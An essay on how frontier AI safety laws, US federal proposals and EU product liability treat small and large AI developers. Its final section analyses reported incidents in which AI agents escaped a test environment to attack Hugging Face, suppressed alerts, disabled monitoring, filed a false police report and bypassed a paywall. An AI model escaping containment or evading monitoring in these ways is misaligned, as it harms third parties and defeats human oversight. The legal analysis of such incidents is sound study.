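| All frontier developers | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents; do not punish staff who disclose dangers | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents; do not punish staff who disclose violations |
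| Large frontier developers only | Publish a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; give staff an anonymous reporting channel | Publish a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; file ownership details and pay a fee | Publish and follow a safety framework; file identifying details and pay a fee; give staff an anonymous reporting channel |
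| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large frontier developers |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

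These laws mainly require disclosure. A large developer's framework must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it will do then, but the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. In Illinois, it must also comply with its own framework. A modest framework requires little of the developer, so the law relies on journalists, customers and rivals to notice. The Illinois audit covers whether the developer obeyed the Act and has adequate internal controls, so an auditor could pass a company that faithfully followed a weak framework.

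The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an annual audit. New York dropped both provisions in March, so none of the three states now imposes the duty central to SB 1047.

New York also cut its maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic took in $1 million in about half an hour. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois fines as applying to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident would apparently break the law without risking a fine under that law.

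### How New York changed its measure of size

New York's original Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total. The amended Act uses revenue instead, so whether a developer counts as large can depend on which measure the legislature chooses.

The amendment removed some companies from the Act's category of large developers and added others. Suppose a start-up has spent $150 million training a frontier model and earns $80 million a year. It was a large developer under the original Act but is not one now. Suppose a second company earns $2 billion a year and, because computing has become cheaper, has trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations for $80 million. The original Act did not count this as a frontier model because it did not cost more than $100 million.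 The amended Act does, so the second company is now a large frontier developer. The change favoured companies that spend heavily before they have many customers, as a start-up with a powerful model is likely to do.

New York also stopped counting models made by knowledge distillation. The definition of distillation published by the New York State Senate covers techniques that use a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A distilled model can be nearly as dangerous as the original while using far less computing power, so the change seems to open the gap that Newsom criticized in 2024.

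The effect on small companies was limited, however. A start-up that had spent $8 million in total on a distilled model did not count as a large developer, because its spending was far below the $100 million threshold. The provision mattered more for big developers, which had to treat their own distilled models as frontier models. A big developer can now release a small, capable model without the report required for a frontier model, unless training the small model itself took more than 10^26 operations.

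The compute threshold can be read in two ways when a company adapts a frontier model. The operations that count towards 10^26 include later fine-tuning and other material changes, and Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. If a court adds the original training to the company's own work, someone who downloads a frontier model and briefly retrains it might count as having trained one. A more sensible reading is that each developer counts only the operations it performed, but then a two-person company that adapts another developer's model has no duties under these laws.

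### What an exempt developer still owes

A company below the thresholds still owes the ordinary duty of reasonable care. SB 1047 would have made this explicit by making its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws. The later laws use thresholds to determine which developers must publish documents and report incidents, which leaves the duty of care unchanged.

Most lawsuits over AI will not involve a catastrophic risk. If a chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a medicine and one patient dies, its developer would not have had to report the danger as a catastrophic risk, whether it has ten employees or is the largest company in the world. The patient's family would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

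A judge should give little weight to a small defendant's argument that the legislature considered companies of its size and decided they did not need a safety framework. The legislature decided which companies must send documents to a regulator, and it may have exempted small firms to reduce their paperwork or the regulator's workload. Courts already treat compliance with a government standard as only some evidence of reasonable care, and an exemption from the standard is even weaker evidence.

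Victims would also gain little by suing a large developer for breaking one of these laws. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A plaintiff could try to use the violation as proof of negligence, but failing to report an accident rarely causes that accident, though it could help cause a later one. If a developer hid a model's escape in March and another copy escaped the same way in June, the June victims could reasonably argue that a prompt report would have protected them.

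The exemptions affect what victims can prove. Someone who sues a large developer can use its published framework to show that it broke its own promises, while a small developer may have written nothing down. But small developers can read the large companies' frameworks for free, which makes it harder for them to say they had never heard of a danger described in them.

### Companies or models?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed focusing frontier AI regulation on the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, instead of on particular models or uses. They made this argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

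Many of the dangers depend on the company as a whole. A developer with fifty models has one security department, one set of managers and one policy on whether engineers may use an unreleased model to write code. A thief who gets past its security can take any of the fifty. Rules that apply to the company also avoid some awkward thresholds, such as one that could have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the newer GPT-5. A small research group would not have to wonder whether its next training run will bring it under the law.

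Company-based rules depend on the assumption that dangerous models come from big companies. That may be true of the first model with a given ability, but it becomes less true as other developers copy that ability. These rules also need a measure of company size, and revenue is a poor one for AI because a model with no customers may still be dangerous.

A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors, trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and sold nothing would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish the report that accompanies a new model only if it deployed the model, and it would not have to tell California or New York about the risks of using the model internally. It would have to report a serious incident, but only after the incident had happened.

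Fast-growing companies fall into a similar gap for a shorter time, because the thresholds use revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $8 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Its models could reach tens of millions of people in the meantime.

The rule that counts affiliates' revenue works better. A large company cannot avoid the $500 million threshold by moving its model into a subsidiary with no revenue. The possibility of such transfers is why a lower standard of care for poor companies is so risky. But the rule applies only to the duties in these laws, so it does not require a parent company to compensate people harmed by its subsidiary.

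### Start-ups and incumbents

Opponents of AI regulation often say that it protects the largest companies. An audit or a compliance department costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules.

The argument is weaker against laws that exempt small companies. In all three states the heaviest duties fall on the incumbents, and a start-up training ordinary models has none. Even a start-up that trains a frontier model has to do fairly little. It must report serious incidents and publish a few pages on the model's uses and restrictions, which the industry already does in documents called model cards. Writing those pages costs little compared with paying for the 10^26 operations used in training.

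The $500 million line could still discourage growth, but probably not by much. A developer with $490 million in revenue is unlikely to turn away a $20 million customer to avoid publishing a safety framework. The risk would be greater if crossing the line brought a restriction such as a long wait for government approval. A large company with other products can wait six months, while a start-up with one product may run out of money. That is a reason for the regulator to decide quickly, but the start-up should still need approval to release an equally dangerous model.

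Legislators can also help small developers without lowering any standard. SB 1047 would have begun planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and the legislature said that computing power should be available to start-ups and academic researchers as well as large companies. If a developer cannot afford the computing time for a long safety test, a grant of computing time lets it run the test, while an exemption only lets it skip the test legally.

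### What falling costs do to a threshold

A threshold based on cost or compute goes out of date as AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of what a model can do, has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a service that costs $13 million to run this year would cost $1 million next year and about $77,000 the year after. A company with a few employees could then offer the public what only a large developer can offer now.

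This estimate covers the cost of using models, but the thresholds in these laws depend on training, which may not get cheaper at the same rate. Even a much slower fall in training costs would matter. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell only threefold a year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years and less than $4 million in three. New models of that ability would have fallen below SB 1047's cost threshold within a year.

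Dropping the cost test, as New York did, solves part of the problem, because a developer that uses 10^26 operations remains covered even when computer chips become cheaper. But better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models.

The threshold will also cover more companies over time, because developers keep using more computing power. An analysis cited by JD Supra projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. Some of those 200 may be unremarkable by then, so developers could have to file reports on many ordinary models while a more dangerous one, trained with a tenth of the computing power, falls below the threshold.

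Revenue does not have this problem, since a company with $500 million in sales is large however cheap computing becomes. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger, and it becomes a weaker one as AI gets cheaper, because a company that can run a dangerous service for $77,000 a year does not need much revenue to stay in business.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, but its recommendations do not change the law. New York gave its new AI office broad power to make rules. If regulators only lower the compute threshold, they will cover more small developers every year, including many with harmless products. A threshold based on what a model can do would better identify risky models, though it would again give developers a reason not to test. Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring a few cheap tests from anyone who releases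 a capable model and imposing the expensive duties only on developers whose models fail.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have tried several of these measures of size in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft copied much of the state laws but applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The laboratory with $5 billion and no sales would therefore not even have had to report an escape.

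The draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, probably including all three frontier laws. It would have left generally applicable laws in place, most clearly negligence law. A small developer would therefore have lost most of its AI-specific duties but kept its ordinary duty of care.

In July the same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity engaged in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition sets no minimum revenue. Two higher tiers, for "large" and "very large" developers, depend on what a company and its affiliates spent on AI over the previous 36 months. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said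 in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

Spending is a better measure of size than revenue for a company that has raised billions and sold little. But according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a developer counts as large only if it has both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory with no sales would still escape the annual audit that starts at this tier. Only very large developers would have an outside organisation judge whether their safety plans are good enough.

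*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts money spent on security and evaluation toward its $1 billion spending threshold. A developer that has spent $990 million could therefore cross the threshold by paying $15 million for better safety tests. Few companies would skip the tests for that reason alone, but Congress could remove this incentive to skip them by leaving safety spending out of the total.

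The Senate's proposal is closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for AI developers. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

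This duty would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and capability is a more direct measure of danger than compute or revenue. If "most advanced" means the best models of the day, the duty would stop covering a model that can help build a weapon once better models appeared, even though the older model would be no less dangerous and many more people could run it. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem.

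The senators also wanted to override state AI laws but had published no text showing how far the override would go, which is the most important detail for small developers. If the override left negligence law in place, as the June draft did, small developers would keep their ordinary duty of care and the largest developers would have a federal duty as well. If it displaced negligence law, a developer whose model fell just short of "most advanced" might owe no duty under either negligence law or the federal law.

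The talks then stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress. The FRONTIER Act has also made little progress. It has been pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new members arrive in January.

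Democrats will then control both chambers. They plan bills to require independent testing of advanced models and to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). A House Democrat had already released a draft in October to make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, included both independent evaluation and developer liability in his plan (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

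President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers of Congress, so a new law is unlikely unless an accident changes that. If one passes, its liability provisions may matter more to small developers than its testing rules, which would mostly cover advanced models. A liability law with no size threshold would apply to whichever company caused the injury.

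## European product liability: the state-of-the-art defence and small firms

The European Union already has a product liability law with no size threshold. A 1985 directive (an EU law that each member state must turn into national law) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A two-person toy maker owes the same compensation as a multinational if the same battery defect causes the same damage.

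The 1985 directive also contained a state-of-the-art defence, which may leave room for arguments about what a small company could have known. Under this defence, which European lawyers usually call the development-risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. If the test were the manufacturer's own knowledge, an AI developer with no research staff would have the strongest defence.

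### Whose knowledge counts?

The United Kingdom put the defence into its Consumer Protection Act 1987 in different words. A manufacturer had to show that "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, sued the UK, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions. A small AI developer might have read the wording even more generously, as a comparison with other small AI developers.

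The European Court of Justice ruled out both readings in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced knowledge in any industry. The manufacturer's actual knowledge and the industry's usual practices are irrelevant, so custom carries even less weight than in an American negligence case.

The Commission still lost because it could not prove that British courts would misinterpret the defence. None had yet interpreted it, and another section of the Act required judges to read it consistently with the directive.

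The European Court of Justice added one limit, that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on sale. It left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. Advocate General Tesauro had advised the court that a single expert's warning was enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if every other expert disagreed. But he would not expect a European manufacturer to know about a study that an academic in Manchuria had published only in a local Chinese-language journal.

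Tesauro's example no longer works well for AI, because Chinese laboratories publish a great deal of AI research and a developer of any size can have a paper translated in seconds. The volume of research is a harder problem for a small developer. Nobody at a five-person start-up can read every paper on how models fail, yet a warning in any one of them might defeat the defence. A court would presumably want something more specific than a prediction that chatbots could harm vulnerable people, but Tesauro did not say how specific a warning has to be.

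### Research that stays inside a laboratory

In 2001 an English judge, Mr Justice Burton, decided the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. In his judgment, reprinted in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, he suggested that unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory was a better example of inaccessible knowledge than research published in Manchuria. He did not have to decide the point, because nobody in the case had hidden any research.

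Burton's suggestion could matter a great deal for AI, because leading developers keep much of their safety research private. Suppose a large laboratory discovers that a series of questions makes a common type of model give dangerous medical advice, and tells nobody. If a start-up's model of the same type later injures a patient, the start-up can argue, following Burton, that the laboratory's finding was not accessible.

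The start-up may still be liable even if nobody had published the defect, because it has to prove that existing knowledge could not have revealed it. If the laboratory found the flaw with a published testing method, the start-up could have used the same method. The start-up has a good defence only if the laboratory used a technique that outsiders did not know. The defence does not help a start-up that knew the technique but could not afford the computing time, because it excuses only a lack of knowledge.

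The laboratory might also argue that if a manufacturer's actual knowledge is irrelevant, its own secret finding doesn't count against it either. Accepting this would reward developers for hiding dangers. A court could easily reject the argument because the research was accessible to the company that carried it out. In a negligence case, the finding would count against the laboratory anyway, since courts expect more care from those with superior knowledge.

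The blood case also raised the question of whether the defence covers a manufacturer that knows about a type of defect but can't tell which items have it. Germany's Federal Supreme Court had rejected the defence for a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack, although the factory carried out seven different inspections. A court in Amsterdam had accepted it for blood containing HIV that no test could yet detect. Burton agreed with the German court, and the patients won, because doctors had known that some blood carried hepatitis even though nobody could identify the infected bags.

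Similarly, every developer knows that language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but nobody can predict which answers will be wrong. On the German view, the defence would not cover a chatbot that makes up a safe dose for a medicine. It would mainly help with kinds of failure that nobody had seen before.

### The 2024 Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law, but only for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The new Directive expressly includes software, which settles a long argument about whether a program is a product. It covers a model that a company gives away in the course of business. It excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside any commercial activity, so a hobbyist is exempt but a start-up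 selling subscriptions is not, however small.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and the Directive lists several, including the product's foreseeable use, its intended users, and whether it can keep learning after release. The list does not include the manufacturer's staff, revenue or experience.

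Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property or data outside professional use. If an AI-written worm wrecked a business's office computers, the business would have to rely on other law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right argued that Europe needs less regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

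The new Directive keeps the state-of-the-art defence but extends the period over which available knowledge counts. Under the old law, that period ended when the product went on sale. Now it lasts as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes any time the manufacturer can still supply software updates. Suppose a start-up launches a tutoring app in January 2027, researchers publish a new way of manipulating such apps in June, and a pupil is hurt that way in September. The start-up could have pleaded under the old rule that nobody knew of the flaw in January, but under the new one it will probably lose, because it could have read the research and updated the app.

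Germany's government bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), is clearer about the date. It holds a manufacturer that keeps control after the sale to the state of knowledge when the product leaves its control. For a model that the developer still hosts, that presumably means the date of the injury. The date is harder to determine for open models, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and the Directive does not say whether that counts as being able to supply an update.

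This rule is demanding for small developers because they have to follow safety research for as long as they run a product. But a developer that cannot keep an old hosted model safe can switch it off, which a toy maker cannot do with toys it has already sold.

### National differences and delays

Member states may exclude the defence. A country that already does so can continue if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of products and show that it is proportionate and in the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence under the old directive, and CMS's *Transposition time updates* reports that Finland proposes to keep its exclusion. A start-up that sells the same app in Helsinki and Berlin may therefore be able to use the defence against its German customers but not its Finnish ones.

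The EU has not postponed the Directive, but some countries are late. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had published only a draft, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), and five days before the deadline the government had still not put a bill before parliament. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many other countries were making little progress. A directive normally binds companies only through national law, so people injured in countries that are late may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

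The EU postponed part of the AI Act, its main law on the safety of AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but kept the requirements on risk management, data and human oversight (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The extension applies equally to large companies and start-ups.

The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties does not suspend liability for injuries, though it may make a defect harder to prove in some cases. Under the new Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Until the high-risk duties apply, a victim cannot use a breach of them to trigger this presumption and will have to prove the defect by other means.

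### One concession to small software makers

The new Directive makes an allowance for size only in claims between businesses. Suppose a ten-person company supplies a voice assistant to a car maker, the assistant fails, and a driver suffers €2 million of harm. The driver can claim the full amount from either company. If the car maker pays, it would normally try to recover some or all of it from the supplier. It cannot do so if it waived that right in their contract and the supplier was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market.

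A small enterprise in EU law has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. These figures include partner and linked companies, much as affiliates count toward the revenue threshold in the American state laws. A firm's size is assessed as of the date its software went on the market, so a start-up that later grows large keeps its protection for the old component.

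The supplier remains fully liable to the driver, and neither a contract nor national law can change that. The concession is therefore much easier to defend than a lower standard of care, which leaves the victim with the loss. The waiver moves the loss to a car maker that chose the supplier, could inspect its software and could have refused to sign. The car maker now has a good reason to test the voice assistant before installing it.

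The waiver has two weaknesses. It leaves the supplier with less to lose from an accident, so if the car maker does not check the supplier's work, nobody may have much reason to be careful. It also does not protect the supplier if the driver sues the supplier first, though most victims would probably sue the car maker, which has more money.

The concession also doesn't help the many small AI companies that build products on a large company's model. As the manufacturer of the finished product, such a company is liable for the defective components it puts in, including the model. It may try to recover the damages it pays from the model's developer under national law, but the developer's standard contract may prevent that, and a start-up lacks the bargaining power to renegotiate it.

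A start-up that substantially modifies someone else's model without the original developer's consent also becomes a manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works well for a refurbished bicycle with new brakes and an old, cracked frame, but it will be difficult to use for a retrained model, because training a model to be friendlier may also change how it answers medical questions.

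### What Americans mean by state of the art

In American product liability law, courts deciding whether a design is defective often ask whether a safer one was feasible. Burton quotes a list of the usual considerations, which includes whether the manufacturer could have removed the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive. This test resembles the Hand formula and gives a developer's size the same limited role.

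Burton held that the cost of a precaution was irrelevant to whether the blood was defective, and so was the fact that no precaution was possible. He quoted a German handbook, according to which a producer must, in extreme cases, stop making an unsafe product. This could apply to a small developer that cannot afford to make its chatbot safe.

The two systems may be closer in practice than this suggests. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton thought the 1985 directive rarely required more of manufacturers than negligence law did. Later English judges have also been more willing than Burton to weigh costs and benefits. In *Two Roads Diverged in a Yellow Wood*, Liu (2003) describes a similar tension between strict liability and negligence in American arguments about the state of the art.

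The difference would still matter for a known danger that nobody can fully fix, such as hidden instructions on web pages that can mislead an AI assistant. An American developer could argue that no feasible design prevents every such attack. In Europe, the state-of-the-art defence would fail because the flaw is well known. The developer would have to argue instead that people are not entitled to expect complete safety from such an assistant. That argument would be easier to make if the developer had warned them clearly.

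### A model bill for American states

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, offered state legislatures a compromise, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Under this proposal, a court would consider the state of the art, but a developer could not avoid liability merely by matching it. The court would also consider whether people could really have controlled the model, whether the developer's security suited the model's abilities, and whether the developer had tested the model properly before release.

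None of these factors depends on the developer's size. The bill's $25 million revenue figure is only one way to show that a company does enough business in a state for the law to apply to it. The bill defines a frontier AI developer much more broadly than the state laws do. A company qualifies if it passes the same compute threshold, or if it develops or controls a model that can handle at least two kinds of mental work and could, without meaningful human control, cause death, serious injury or severe psychological harm. Many ordinary chatbots might fit that description, so even a two-person company could count as a frontier developer.

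The bill helps small companies mostly as customers. Routine fine-tuning would not make a start-up responsible in place of the original developer. A contract that made the start-up cover a frontier developer's liability would be void. The Future of Life Institute says developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to companies that have little ability to test the model or make it safe. But under the rule against such contracts, a ten-person developer of a powerful model probably could not rely on a car maker's promise to bear the loss, as it can under the European waiver.

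### The reason not to look for dangers

Some critics of AI liability argue that it discourages developers from investigating their own models. The rule on superior knowledge can have this effect, and an internal report on a danger may also become evidence against the developer that wrote it. Less investigation would be a serious problem, because the public relies heavily on the developers of the most advanced models to find out what those models can do.

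An objective standard of knowledge answers part of this argument. Suppose a well-known test costs €20,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would cost €500,000 to fix and cause €2 million of harm if left unfixed. Testing, including any repair, then costs €70,000 on average and prevents €200,000 of expected harm. If liability depended only on what the developer actually knew, the developer could skip the test and pay nothing. Under the European rule, skipping it would bring an expected liability of €200,000, because the flaw was discoverable, so the developer is better off testing.

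The answer fails for dangers that nobody yet knows how to find. Suppose a laboratory could spend €5 million inventing a test with a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would cost €10 million to fix and would otherwise do €200 million of harm. The research and possible repair would cost €6 million on average and prevent €20 million of expected harm, so the research is well worth doing. But if the laboratory does not do it, the flaw remains undiscoverable, the defence succeeds, and the laboratory pays nothing, so the defence gives it a financial reason not to invent the test.

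Finland's approach removes that reward. Without the defence, the laboratory would face €20 million in expected damages and would gain by spending €6 million to avoid them. Abolishing the defence would mostly influence large laboratories, because a judgment-proof developer would still have little to lose by skipping the research. That is a minor drawback here, since large laboratories are the ones able to do such research. A more serious drawback is that companies would also have to pay for harm that no affordable research could have prevented, and some might withdraw useful products or never launch them.

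Even under Finland's rule, a developer may prefer not to create records. The new Directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A developer that withholds its test results risks a presumption that the product was defective, but one that never ran tests has no results to withhold. The Directive reduces this advantage with another presumption, for cases so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the developer must disprove it, which may be hard without test results.

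The model bill is stricter about missing evidence. A court would treat inadequate testing as a reason to find an AI model defective. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and similar records for six years, and a court could infer that any records they fail to produce were unfavourable to them. A two-person company could afford to keep these records. However, the bill requires only testing that is reasonable for the model, so it too gives a laboratory little reason to invent a new test.

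Under the objective test, a laboratory's decision whether to publish a danger it has discovered affects other developers and their users. While the finding is secret, small developers may be able to plead that the flaw was undiscoverable, and people injured by their products may get no compensation. Once the finding is published, small developers lose that defence but can protect their users. A duty on large laboratories to share serious safety findings would therefore make a single standard of knowledge fairer to small companies without lowering it for anyone.

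## Lawsuits against AI developers, large and small

The lawsuits now before American courts also center on what a developer knew and should have known. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

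OpenAI had been testing experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. It later said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state counts about 700 agents and 17,600 attacker actions over roughly two and a half days (Headwaters Wire, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*). OpenAI acknowledges that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

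Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct endangers the public enough to be a public nuisance. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay penalties. Because he did not sue for negligence, a judgment in his favor may not settle how much care a developer has to take. But he alleges a foreseeable danger, known faults and missing precautions, and Hugging Face would have to prove much the same facts if it sued for negligence. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

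### Which allegations depend on OpenAI's size?

Bonta writes in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that AI companies must develop their models safely "like any business". He does not argue in the introduction that OpenAI owed the public more care because it is rich, and several of his main allegations would apply equally to a company with two employees.

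One allegation is that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". Several state attorneys general had made the same complaint in an August letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. They wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated, and that the agent escaped through a software vulnerability. OpenAI may reply that it did not know about the vulnerability, but a developer whose models can find unknown flaws in other people's software should expect them to find one in the test environment too. So should a start-up that tests an open model's hacking ability on a rented machine.

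Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it experiments with its models. This can be reasonable, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. But a model without safeguards is more dangerous if it escapes, so the Hand formula justifies spending more on containment. The same is true for a hobbyist who downloads a model and removes its refusals.

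The allegation about monitoring is similar. OpenAI had hundreds of agents running and did not notice for days that they were attacking another company. A start-up could not afford a team to watch that many agents around the clock, but it could run ten agents instead of 700 and stop the test before the staff go home. It could also put the monitoring software where the agents can't reach it. This matters because, as Boone reports, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

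Other allegations depend on what OpenAI knew, which matters because superior knowledge can raise the level of care a court expects. Bonta says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A public-interest law group had already made a similar claim in its own suit, described in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. These allegations would not fit a start-up that had never run such a test.

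According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure attracted more attention than any other in the complaint, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Suppose a large developer runs 100,000 tests and its agents escape in 80 of them, while a start-up runs 50 tests and has one escape. The start-up's escape rate is 2%, which is 25 times the large developer's 0.08%, but the large developer has had 80 warnings and the start-up only one. The count is therefore better evidence that OpenAI had reason to expect an escape than that it was more careless than other developers.

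Even as evidence that OpenAI had been warned, the number of incidents is incomplete without their dates. Bonta says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI could have acted only on incidents it had already discovered, or would have discovered by then with proper monitoring.

The difference between OpenAI and a small developer is also shrinking, because the July attack was front-page news. Before then, a small developer might have said it had never imagined its agents would break out of a test and attack a stranger, but a developer of any size would find that hard to say now.

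The remedies would affect large and small companies differently. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 attacker actions, each would owe $44 million. An order to give up profits would take nothing from a developer that had none. An order to stop testing until the environment is secure would be effective against a company of any size, including one too poor to be deterred by damages.

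### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Bonta disputes this, complaining that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

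Pusateri may well be right that other developers have the same problem. Four days before California's lawsuit, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that AI agents submitted a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The news reports they cite attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models.

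In a negligence case, this would be an argument from custom, with the same weakness as the tug owner's argument about radios. If every major lab loses control of its agents, perhaps no reasonable precaution would prevent it, or perhaps all of them have been testing too quickly and with too little containment. A court would have to ask which precautions were available in July and what they would have cost.

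*‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and using much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because companies might then hesitate to make them. Courts can allow the evidence for other purposes, such as rebutting a defendant's claim that nothing more was feasible. OpenAI's improvements may matter more in a case against the next developer whose agents escape, since that developer will have had the chance to copy them.

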